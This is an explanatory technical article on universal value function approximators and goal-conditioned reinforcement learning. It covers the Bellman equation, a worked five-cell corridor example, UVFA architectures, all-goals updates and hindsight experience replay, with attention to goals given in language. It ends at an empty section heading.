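# Universal value functions and goal-conditioned policies: can one Bellman equation cover goals given in language?

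## Value functions, the Bellman equation and goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many of its methods depend on a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its present situation. An ordinary value function applies to a single task. A universal value function also takes a goal as input, so one learned function can estimate how well the agent can do at many goals. A goal-conditioned policy selects the agent's next action based on the situation and the goal.

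In the early work, goals were places to reach in a maze. Robots and software agents now receive goals as sentences, such as "put the red cup on the shelf". The Bellman equation, which underlies most methods for learning values, works on numerical rewards, so whether it can cover goals given in language depends on how a sentence is converted into a reward.

### States, rewards and values

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

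The return is the sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes of the discount factor. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no end, and it favours reaching a reward early. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also interpret $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, which becomes useful once goals are introduced.

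The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when it first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Since the return equals the first reward plus $\gamma$ times the rest, the values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

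For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

An agent that knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without further planning by taking the highest-valued action in each state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) stresses that the value functions are the unique solutions of the Bellman equations. Because of this uniqueness, an algorithm can learn the true value function by looking for a function whose value at every state agrees with the rewards and the values at neighbouring states, without adding up rewards over endless futures.

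### A corridor of five cells

A simple example has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent steps left or right, and every step succeeds except a step left from cell 1, where a wall keeps the agent in place. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps give 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

In cell 4 the best action is to step right, which gives an immediate reward of 1, so $V^*(4) = 1$. In cell 3 the same action gives no reward and leads to cell 4, so $V^*(3) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Cell 2 is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and cell 1 is worth 0.729. In cell 3, stepping right has the action value 0.9 and stepping left has the action value $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, so the agent should step right. For an agent that steps left or right with equal probability, we solve the fixed-policy equation instead of the optimal one, and the values are lower in every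 cell.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps to cell 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Value under the best policy | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Value under a coin-toss policy | 0.275 | 0.336 | 0.472 | 0.712 |

Suppose the values are unknown and every estimate starts at 0. A Bellman backup replaces the estimate for a state with the right-hand side of the equation, computed from the current estimates. At cell 4, stepping right gives $1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ and stepping left gives 0, so the new estimate is 1. Only this cell changes in the first sweep. In the second sweep, the backup at cell 3 gives $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, and after two more sweeps all four values are correct. The largest error goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and then 0. Murphy states the general rule that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge whatever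 their initial values.

### Learning from experience

Those sweeps need the transition probabilities, which an agent in a new environment does not have. Temporal-difference (TD) learning performs backups on the transitions that the agent happens to experience. After a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with reward $r_t$, it moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

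If the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.5 and the estimates at cells 3 and 4 are 0 and 1, one step from cell 3 to cell 4 raises the estimate at cell 3 to 0.45. A second such step raises it to 0.675.

The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the Monte Carlo return, the discounted reward that the agent collected. If the agent starts in cell 3 and moves through cells 2, 3 and 4 to cell 5, the reward comes on the fourth step, so the return from the start is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. This target doesn't depend on earlier estimates, but it varies a good deal between episodes because every chance event along the way affects it. A TD target is available after one step and varies less, but it includes the current estimate for the next state, so an error there passes into the state before it.

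The same walk's return of 0.729 reflects the wandering policy that produced it, while the value of cell 3 under the best policy is 0.9. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, uses the same data to estimate values under the best policy. It moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where the maximum selects the best next action, regardless of what the agent did next. The agent can therefore learn from the detour to cell 2 what a step to the left is worth if it acts well afterwards. Learning the value of one policy from experience that another produced is called off-policy learning. Watkins proved that the Q-learning estimates converge to the optimal values under certain assumptions, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

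Both that proof and the error rule for sweeps apply to tables with a separate entry for each state. Large problems have too many states for a table. A kitchen with ten objects, each in one of a hundred places, has $10^{20}$ arrangements, and there are far more possible camera images. The agent therefore learns a function $V(s;\theta)$, often a neural network, with far fewer parameters $\theta$ than there are states. Changing $\theta$ to correct the value of one state also changes the values of similar states, so the function can give a sensible value for a state the agent has never visited, though that value can also be wrong.

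### Turning a goal into a reward

The reward in the corridor example came with the task. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, observed that a value function depends on the reward and the rule for ending an episode as much as on the policy, and that one can replace either the reward or the rule at will. They used the prefix "pseudo-" for replacements that do not belong to the original task. For example, a pseudo-termination at the halfway point of a race defines a valid value function that counts reward only up to that point, although the runners continue to the finish.

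For a goal that is a state $g$, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, wrote the two replacements as follows. The pseudo-reward $R_g(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the step lands in $g$ and the episode was not already over, and 0 otherwise. The pseudo-discount $\gamma_g(s')$ is 0 if $s'$ is the goal, and the ordinary discount factor otherwise. The optimal equation keeps its form:

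$$Q_g^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R_g(s,a,s') + \gamma_g(s') \max_{a'} Q_g^*(s',a')\big]$$

A discount of 0 at the goal excludes all later rewards from the value. Otherwise, an agent in the corridor could stay in cell 5 by pushing against the end wall and collect a reward of 1 at every step. Cell 4 would then have a value of 10, and the values would measure staying at the goal rather than reaching it.

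The reward and the discount depend on the goal, but the transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ do not. Moving the goal from cell 5 to cell 2 changes the values but leaves the corridor the same. Murphy distinguishes such problems from multi-task learning, where the dynamics may also differ between tasks. Because the dynamics are fixed, experience gathered on the way to one goal is also evidence about others.

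Some researchers prefer to give a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, with no discount. The value is then the negative of the temporal distance, which is the expected number of steps left. In a deterministic environment the two forms rank actions identically, since a goal $d$ steps away has the discounted value $\gamma^{d-1}$. When moves can fail, the two forms may rank them differently, because a small risk of a very long delay greatly increases the average number of steps but only slightly reduces the average discounted reward.

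### Goal-reaching before 2015

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, used this step-counting form for goals that change during learning. The method, DG-learning, keeps a table $DG(s,a,g)$ of the expected number of steps from $s$ to $g$ when the first action is $a$. An entry is 0 if $s = g$, and otherwise it is 1 plus the smallest expected entry at the next state. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling pointed out that one observed step can update the entries for every goal at once, because the goal is used only for bookkeeping in each update. With this addition, DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as Q-learning to learn to reach changing goals. The drawback was the table's size, since it has an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, or 40,000 entries for a grid of 100 cells with four moves. Each goal's entries are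 also separate from all the others.

Yet the values for different goals in one environment have much in common. Foster and Dayan (2002), in *Structure in the Space of Value Functions*, computed optimal values in three grid mazes of 96, 98 and 256 cells and found that the values jumped at the same walls wherever the goal was. They fitted a statistical model that divided each maze into fragments using only the values, not the cells' locations. In the largest maze, which had four rooms, the values for 4 goals produced nearly the same division as the values for all 256. An agent that received the fragments as extra input learned to reach new goals faster. In a last experiment, Foster and Dayan used the fragments to describe both the goal and the agent's location in one estimate $U(x,g)$, and this agent needed fewer steps to reach goals it had not met before. The experiments show that the shared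 structure exists and is useful, but they are weaker as a method for learning because the fragments came from optimal values that had to be available beforehand.

Horde, a system that Sutton and colleagues ran on a physical robot, consisted of many small learners, or "demons", each with its own policy, pseudo-reward, termination rule and value function. A robot can follow only one policy at a time, and its behaviour will match a given demon's policy for just a few steps in a row. Off-policy learning lets the demon learn from those short stretches, and algorithms that did so reliably with function approximation were only a few years old at the time.

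In one experiment, the robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random for 100,000 time steps, while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight came close to optimal. A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps, so training all eight one after another would have taken about 200,000. In another experiment, a demon learned to turn and drive towards a lamp from about eight and a half hours of random driving.

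These goals were modest, and most only required turning to the right angle, but the results showed that an agent can learn several goal-directed policies from one stream of undirected experience. Horde could not estimate values for a goal that had no demon. Schaul and colleagues argued that a system that learns each value function separately cannot use structure the goals share, and they replaced the collection with one function that takes the goal as an input.

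### Three requirements for a goal in language

In the corridor, a goal is a cell number. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a definition broad enough to cover language, in which a goal consists of a compact representation that the agent receives as input and a function that measures progress towards the goal. A sentence readily supplies the representation, but the progress function is harder to supply for "put the red cup on the shelf" than for "cell 5".

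The goal must be expressible as a reward on single transitions and a termination rule, so that an agent that maximises the reward carries out the instruction. For the red cup, this looks easy. The agent gets a reward of 1 on the transition that leaves the cup standing on the shelf, and the episode ends. This works as long as the state includes the cup's position. "Put the cup back where you found it" is harder to express because the right reward depends on where the cup was earlier.

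A goal must also be checkable, because something has to compute the reward. In a grid world, comparing two cell numbers is enough. A robot in a kitchen has camera images with no label for "on the shelf", so it needs a success detector, a function that takes the images and the goal sentence and returns whether the goal has been met. If the detector accepts a cup that the gripper is still holding just above the shelf, backups will spread the false reward to all the states that lead there, and the agent will learn to hold the cup above the shelf instead of putting it down.

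Lastly, the goal must be learnable, meaning that the learned function gives correct values for goals it was not trained on. An agent may have practised "put the blue cup on the shelf" and "put the red cup in the sink" without ever being rewarded for putting the red cup on the shelf. The Bellman equation determines the correct values for this new instruction, but a network trained on the other two may not produce them. As Foster and Dayan remarked, the exact values do not matter if the resulting policy is right, and often it is enough to order the values of neighbouring states correctly. If every value is 0.1 too high, the robot still reaches for the red cup, but if reaching for the blue cup is ranked even slightly higher, it picks the wrong cup.

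## Making the goal an input to the value function

With the goal as an argument, the separate functions $Q_g^*(s,a)$ become one function $Q^*(s,a,g)$, and the Bellman optimality equation becomes

$$Q^*(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R_g(s,a,s') + \gamma_g(s') \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a',g)\big]$$

The pseudo-reward $R_g$ and the pseudo-discount $\gamma_g$ are the same as before. The best value available from a state is $V^*(s,g) = \max_a Q^*(s,a,g)$.

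### Why the equation still holds

Suppose the goal stays the same for a whole episode. The pair $(s,g)$ then behaves like a state of a larger MDP, in which an action changes $s$ as usual and leaves $g$ alone:

$$\tilde p\big((s',g')\,|\,(s,g),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } g' = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the corridor, the larger MDP has 25 states, five cells for each of five goals. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (2022) describes this construction and notes that an optimal policy for the larger MDP is also optimal for the original problem with goals. Any existing reinforcement learning algorithm therefore applies.

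The convergence argument carries over as well. Let $TQ$ stand for the estimates after one sweep of backups over all states, actions and goals. When we subtract the true values from the new estimates, the rewards cancel. If $\gamma_g$ never exceeds some $\gamma$ below 1, what remains satisfies

$$\big|TQ(s,a,g) - Q^*(s,a,g)\big| \le \gamma \max_{s',a'} \big|Q(s',a',g) - Q^*(s',a',g)\big|$$

The right-hand side contains only errors for goal $g$, so each sweep multiplies the largest error for that goal by at most $\gamma$, however wrong the estimates for other goals are. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, describe the discrete-state case as the usual Bellman operator "in parallel for every goal state".

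The argument depends on the goal staying fixed throughout an episode, which most training procedures guarantee. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), for example, draws a goal at the start of each episode and keeps it to the end. If a person can change the instruction during an episode, $g'$ may differ from $g$, and the values have to account for how goals change.

Continuous states cause a different problem. A robot arm that moves in continuous space with some noise has zero probability of landing exactly on $g$, so it never receives a reward for doing so. Blier and colleagues avoid this by learning a density over goals instead of a value for each one, but they found that the equation may then have more than one solution, with the smallest being the natural choice. The more common remedy is to reward the agent for getting close enough to the goal. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action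 Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), the reward is 1 whenever the relevant features of the state are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the goal. Each goal is then a small region that the agent can enter, and the bound above applies again.

When the goal is an event rather than a place, the pseudo-discount may need to depend on the whole transition, not just the state reached. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a taxi in a small grid that should pick up a passenger and deliver them, with a cost for every step. Suppose the discount is 0 in any state where the taxi is at the pick-up point with the passenger aboard. The learned policy picks up the passenger and then keeps driving away and coming back, because each time it comes back, the zero discount cancels all later costs. White instead makes the discount depend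 on the transition, so that it is 0 only on the step when the passenger gets in, and the taxi then completes the delivery. The goal-conditioned equation only requires replacing $\gamma_g(s')$ with $\gamma_g(s,a,s')$.

White also proved contraction bounds for the values of a fixed policy under such discounts, whether or not the task ends. These bounds matter when the reward counts steps, because the discount is then 1 until the agent reaches the goal, and the simple bound above no longer gives a contraction. *AdaGamma* (2026) has a related result for discounts that vary by state but stay below a limit less than 1. Differences between estimates are weighted by the product of the discounts along the trajectory.

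The goal $g$ can be a cell number, a photograph or a sentence, provided that $R_g$ and $\gamma_g$ give a number for every transition. This makes the Bellman equation easy to extend to many goals, but the extension by itself adds very little. The values for one goal never appear in the equation for another, so the larger MDP is a set of separate problems with the same dynamics. An agent benefits from combining them because it can use the same experience and the same parameters for every goal.

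### The corridor with every cell as a goal

If any of the five cells in the corridor can be the goal, the optimal values form a table. A dash means the agent is already at the goal.

| Agent's cell | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | – |

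The last column repeats the values from the single-goal example. Every entry is $0.9^{k-1}$, where $k$ is the number of steps to the goal.

Suppose the agent steps right from cell 3 to cell 4. The step is the same whatever the agent was trying to reach, so it gives a target for $Q(3,\text{right},g)$ for every goal $g$ except cell 3, where the agent started. If the values at cell 4 are already correct, the targets are as follows.

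| Goal | Reward | Discount at cell 4 | Value of cell 4 | Target for stepping right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

For goals 1 and 2 the step went the wrong way, and the targets correctly include the extra steps needed to walk back. The update can use the step because it is off-policy. It calculates the value of cell 4 for goal 2 as if the agent turned round there, whether or not it did.

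The difference is larger at the start of learning. In the earlier example, an agent heading for cell 5 starts in cell 3 and passes through cells 2, 3 and 4. If all estimates are 0 and the learning rate is 1, Q-learning for goal 5 alone changes one entry, the value of stepping right from cell 4. Updating for every goal changes four, one for each cell the agent entered. If the agent replays the same four transitions from memory, it also learns that stepping right is worth 0.9 from cell 2 when the goal is cell 4, and from cell 3 when the goal is cell 5. Kaelbling used this kind of update for tables of step counts, and Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018) later applied it to neural networks in *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. Goal relabelling makes these updates for a selection of goals.

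The column for goal 1 stays all zeros after any number of repetitions, because the walk never entered cell 1. A person could easily guess its values from the other columns, since each has the same shape around a different cell. The goal is made an input because a function with shared parameters might generalize across goals in this way, which a table cannot do.

### Two ways to combine a state and a goal

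A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is one parameterised function, $V(s,g;\theta)$ or $Q(s,a,g;\theta)$, trained to match the optimal values for all the goals in a chosen set. Schaul and colleagues considered two kinds of neural network for it. The simpler kind joins the state and the goal into one input and must learn how they interact.

The other kind has two streams. One network $\phi$ turns the state into a vector of $n$ numbers, its embedding, and another network $\psi$ does the same for the goal. A simple function $h$ then combines the two vectors into a value, usually by a dot product:

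$$V(s,g;\theta) = \phi(s) \cdot \psi(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(s)\,\psi_i(g)$$

The corridor shows why such a simple combination can work. When the goal lies to the right of the agent, the value $0.9^{\,g-s-1}$ is the product of $0.9^{-s}$, which depends only on the agent's cell, and $0.9^{\,g-1}$, which depends only on the goal. So one number per cell and one per goal reproduce all ten entries above the diagonal of the table. Goals to the left need a different pair of numbers, so the whole table requires longer vectors.

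When goals are themselves states, the two streams can share their first layers, so what the network learns about recognising a place as a state also helps it recognise that place as a goal. Schaul and colleagues call this a partially symmetric architecture. If every move is reversible, the value of going from $s$ to $g$ equals the value of going from $g$ to $s$, as in the corridor table, and a single network can serve for both streams. A single network would be wrong for an environment with a one-way door, because the two values can differ there.

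### Training on known values

Most of the experiments in the 2015 paper are supervised. They train a network on the optimal values for some pairs of state and goal, then test how well it predicts the values for the rest. This avoids the difficulty of learning values from rewards and isolates the third requirement, that the function be accurate for goals it wasn't trained on.

The direct method is to adjust all the parameters at once to reduce the squared error on the known values. For the two-stream network, Schaul and colleagues also devised a two-stage procedure. The first stage puts the known values in a matrix with one row for each observed state and one column for each observed goal. A standard factorisation algorithm then finds a vector for each row and each column so that their dot products approximate the known entries. The algorithm uses only these entries, not the features of the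 states and goals. In the second stage, $\phi$ learns to map each state to its row vector and $\psi$ learns to map each goal to its column vector. These two regression problems can be solved separately. An optional third stage fine-tunes both networks together.

In a grid with two rooms of 7 by 7 cells, the two-stage procedure reached a given quality about ten times faster than direct training. In slides on the work, Schaul and colleagues reported a speedup of 10 to 100 times. The comparison excludes factorisation time, which was much shorter than regression time. A network that joins state and goal into one input cannot use the procedure because it has no separate state and goal embeddings to train.

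The experiments used two small environments, a four-room maze and Lava World. Lava World has cells of deadly lava and doors that teleport the agent to the next room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The main measure was policy quality. The experimenters had an agent choose actions with higher estimated values more often and averaged its discounted reward over all starting states. They rescaled the result so that an optimal policy scores 1 and a uniformly random one scores 0.

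Short embeddings were enough for a near-optimal policy. Lengthening them further barely improved the policy but kept reducing the error in the values. In the four-room maze, three numbers per state captured much of the structure. One separated the corners of a room from its interior, and the other two together seemed to indicate which room the agent was in. This agrees with Foster and Dayan's finding that values for different goals divide a maze along the same walls.

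Factorisation can also estimate a missing entry for a state and goal by taking the product of their two vectors, provided the matrix has other entries in the same row and column. Schaul and colleagues found that policy quality declined gradually as they removed a growing share of the entries. However, an entirely new goal has an empty column, so factorisation cannot produce an embedding for it. The network $\psi$ must compute the embedding from the goal's description, which requires identifying what sort of goal it is.

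To test this, they trained a UVFA in a one-room Lava World on a random half of all possible goals, with both states and goals represented as grids of pixels. The network gave useful values for the other half. Because the training goals were scattered over the room, most test goals had training goals close by, so the network needed only to interpolate. The trained network was also a good starting point for further learning. In a three-room version, it reached good performance on the test goals after about 1,000 samples, compared with 100,000 for a network trained from scratch.

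A harder test used the four-room maze, with all the training goals in three rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. The network had seen the fourth room's cells as states on the way to other goals, but never as goals, so it could succeed only by transferring what it knew about those cells from one stream to the other through the shared layers. Policy quality on the test goals was 24%, plus or minus 8%, which is clearly better than random movement but leaves about three quarters of the gap to optimal behaviour. This is evidence that extrapolation is possible in an environment where states and goals have the same format, but it gives little reason to rely on it.

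### Learning from rewards

Schaul and colleagues tried two methods for training a UVFA when the correct values are not known. In the more cautious one, which relies on Horde, a limited number of demons learn values for their own goals. These values fill the matrix, with one row for each transition in the history and one column for each demon. The two-stage procedure then trains a UVFA that also covers other goals.

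In a three-room Lava World, the UVFA was trained on values learned by 12 demons and tested on 25 other goals. Its predictions became reasonable fairly abruptly once the demons had collected enough experience, and its error was no larger on the new goals than on the original 12. It began to overfit after very long training.

The same method worked on images from the Atari game Ms Pacman. Each goal was to eat a particular pellet, and the network's goal input was that pellet's screen coordinates. The team trained 150 demons from the screen images and used 29 of them to train the UVFA. For five pellets outside that set, the UVFA's value maps closely resembled those learned by the pellets' own demons. The demons' values were also estimates, so the comparison shows agreement with a larger Horde, not with the true values. The paper's only assessment of the resulting behaviour is a preliminary judgement,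 without figures, that it was decent.

The other method does without demons and applies Q-learning directly to the universal function. The agent picks a stored transition and a goal at random and moves its estimate towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

$$Q(s_t,a_t,g) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s_t,a_t,g) + \eta\,\big[r_g + \gamma_g \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a',g)\big]$$

Here $r_g$ is the pseudo-reward for goal $g$ on that transition. The convergence argument from the beginning of this section applies to a table, where this update changes one entry. In a network, the update also changes the values of other states and other goals. Later updates use some of those values as targets, so an error can grow over repeated updates. Schaul and colleagues found that learning tended to become unstable and that a much smaller learning rate sometimes helped but slowed convergence.

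Their better remedy was to restrict the output. Values for reaching a goal lie between 0 and 1, so they replaced the dot product by a function of the distance between the embeddings:

$$h(\phi,\psi) = \gamma^{\,\lVert \phi - \psi \rVert}$$

This formula always gives a value between 0 and 1, and the distance between two embeddings acts as an estimate of the number of steps. If the embeddings in the corridor were the cell numbers, the formula would give $0.9^{|s-g|}$, which is every entry of the table multiplied by 0.9, so the best actions would be unchanged. However, the formula cannot represent the values of a goal with larger or negative rewards.

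With this output, they trained a UVFA on a two-room Lava World of 10 by 10 cells for 10,000 updates and withheld a varying share of the state-goal pairs. The policy never became fully optimal, but it generalised well when training covered at least about a quarter of the pairs. This test is easier than the one with the fourth room, because a goal withheld with one state could still appear in training with others.

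Later work removed much of the need for the two-stage procedure, though some instability remained. *Unicorn* (Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues, 2018) trained a UVFA end to end in a three-dimensional room full of objects. The agent saw only what was in front of it, and its goal was to collect objects of one type, such as chairs of one colour. One part of the network turned the images into a goal-independent description of the state, and two further layers combined it with the goal. The learner used every stretch of experience to compute targets for all the training goals, and it cut a goal's target short at the point where the agent's action differed from the one called for by that goal.

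One network learned the tasks for all 16 types of object (four shapes in four colours) using less total experience than 16 separately trained agents. When Mankowitz and colleagues trained an agent on only 12 of the combinations, it also collected the other four types of object well without additional training. These four goals combined familiar shapes and colours, much like the instruction about the red cup and the shelf. The network did not use a store of old experience or a slowly changing copy of itself for computing targets, both standard ways to stabilise training. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that the large and varied supply of new experience made them unnecessary.

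Other systems still had to bound the values. Pardo and colleagues clipped their targets to the range from 0 to 1. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, report that their method's values often diverged until they passed the outputs through a function with the same range.

### Goals as outputs

Unlike a UVFA, which takes the goal as an input, the networks in these two later systems take only the state and output a value for every combination of action and goal at once. To act, the agent uses only the outputs for its current goal. Since one pass through the network gives the values for all goals, one transition can update all of them with little extra computation.

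Pardo and colleagues compared the two designs on random mazes of 16 by 16 cells. They trained each network on about a million transitions from 2,317 mazes, then measured how often it chose the right first step towards each possible goal in ten new mazes. After a million training steps, the best network with goals as outputs was right 99% of the time. The network with the goal as an input had learned to give nearby goals higher values but little else, and it ignored the walls. Part of this gap comes from another design difference, since the best network kept the full resolution of the maze throughout. A version that compressed the image also had trouble with distant goals, though it still did better than the network with the goal as an input.

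Matthews and colleagues compared networks with goals as inputs and as outputs in the game Craftax, using 512 goals that ranged from standing next to a tree to crafting a diamond pickaxe. Updating every goal through the outputs made training 34% slower than updating one goal. Feeding every goal through the input of a conventional network was a further 264 times slower. On the full game, the network with goals as outputs had a higher average success rate than the baselines with the goal as an input, mainly because it learned more of the hard goals. It often did worse on easy goals. Matthews and colleagues suggest that this is because it has to spread its capacity over all 512 goals on every step, while a network given the goal as an input can devote all its computation to that goal.

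Their best agents combined both designs. In one version, the agent acted on a weighted average of the two networks' values. A conventional network on its own never succeeded at the goal of collecting a piece of coal. In the combined agent, the network with goals as outputs learned a rough policy from times the agent had picked up coal by accident. This policy produced enough successes for the conventional network to learn a much better one.

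There is more reason to make the goal an input when goals are given in language. A network with a separate set of outputs for each goal treats the goals as unrelated and needs a complete list of them before training, so it has no output for a new sentence. A network that takes the goal as an input will return a value for the new sentence, and that value has some chance of being right because similar sentences can have similar representations.

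### Universal over a chosen set

In the 2015 paper, "universal" means only that the value function covers any goal in a set $G$ that the designer has chosen. Schaul and colleagues give several examples of $G$, including a list of goal states, all the subsets of that list, a continuous family of regions, and vectors that describe arbitrary pseudo-reward functions. The last is very broad, and such a set could include a sentence if it came with a reward function. But they test only target states and pellets, and they explicitly set aside the "thorny issue" of where goals come from and how to represent them.

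The paper suggests that a function covering many goals could support a higher-level policy whose actions are goals. This policy might first choose the doorway and then the far corner of the next room, and the agent would pursue each goal by following the highest values until it arrives. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) uses UVFAs in agents of this kind, and *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) extends universal values to options, which are sub-policies that run for several steps before the agent chooses again.

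In the experiments with target states, the reward was easy to check and the goal had the same format as the state, a grid of pixels. Language does not offer this shared format, which allowed the two streams to share layers and made the partial success in the fourth room possible. The Craftax goals already lack this advantage, since a goal such as "stand next to a tree" fits many states and a single state can satisfy several goals. The game can still check each goal directly from the agent's observation. The words "put the red cup on the shelf" have no features in common with a robot's camera images until further training connects the two.

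## Learning about many goals from the same experience

A sparse reward, such as 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, is easy to define for any target state, but an untrained agent seldom collects it. Until the agent first reaches a goal, every backup for that goal has a target of 0 and leaves the initial estimate of 0 unchanged.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* gives a simple example with a row of $n$ bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern, which changes each episode. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so the agent almost never receives anything but −1. Extra rewards for visiting new patterns don't help, because there are too many to visit.

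### Hindsight experience replay

The paper's remedy, hindsight experience replay (HER), is a form of goal relabelling, which treats a recorded trajectory as an attempt at a goal it did reach. Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor starts in cell 3, aims for cell 1 and walks the wrong way, through cell 4 to cell 5. HER then works as follows:

1. It stores both steps in a memory, the replay buffer, together with the goal, cell 1. Both rewards are 0.
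2. It stores a second copy of the steps with the goal changed to cell 5, where the episode ended.
3. It computes the rewards again for the new goal. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 still earns 0, but the step from cell 4 to cell 5 now earns 1.
4. It performs ordinary backups on both copies. If the learning rate is 1 and the last step comes first, stepping right towards cell 5 gets a value of 1 in cell 4 and 0.9 in cell 3.

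Both values are correct, although the agent never tried to reach cell 5.

Like the all-goals updates, HER requires an off-policy method such as Q-learning, because the agent chose these steps while pursuing a different goal. But HER selects only a few goals for each transition, so it also works when the possible goals form a continuous range.

In the bit-flipping task, Q-learning with a neural network solved problems of up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 bits with hindsight experience replay (HER).

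The main experiments, from 2017, used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to push a box to a point on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a point out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was within a fixed distance of the target. The learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabelling, but with it the arm succeeded almost every time at pushing and lifting. Sliding succeeded as often only when HER drew its replacement goals from later states in the same episode, instead of always using the final state. Four or eight replacement goals per transition worked best.

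The lifting task needed some help, so half of the training episodes started with the box already in the gripper. On a physical robot, the resulting policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After retraining with about 1 cm of random noise in the observations, it succeeded in all 5. Five trials are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that a policy trained in simulation on sparse rewards could work on real hardware.

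The team also tried denser rewards that increased as the object approached the target. The arm learned none of the tasks with these rewards, with or without HER. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, because an agent that cannot yet push accurately loses reward whenever it moves the box the wrong way.

### What relabelling requires

HER needs a function $f_g(s)$ that is 1 if state $s$ satisfies goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. It also needs a map $m$ from each state to a goal that the state satisfies, so that $f_{m(s)}(s) = 1$. If the goals are target states, $m$ returns the state itself. For the robot arm, it returns the object's position. *Hindsight Experience Replay* calls this assumption not very restrictive, which is fair for positions and other measured quantities.

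Relabelling with sentences requires a person or a trained model to supply the description, because sentences don't come with a map from states to goals. Suppose a robot is told to "put the red cup on the shelf" and leaves the cup in the sink. "Put the red cup in the sink" would be a good replacement, but the camera images and joint angles don't contain those words. Many other sentences also fit the final state, and some describe things the robot didn't cause, such as a window that was open all along.

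HER has a separate problem when outcomes are random, even if the goals are target states, because it picks the replacement goal after the outcome is known. Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this in a grid where the shortest path runs along a cliff and random slips can push the agent over the edge. When the agent falls, relabelling turns the episode into a success at some other goal, so the agent learns about the original goal mainly from episodes in which it didn't fall. It therefore underestimates the danger and walks along the edge, whereas the optimal policy keeps its distance. The same hindsight bias inflates the value of any action that reaches a goal only occasionally, but it disappears in deterministic environments.

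### Training targets for fixed datasets

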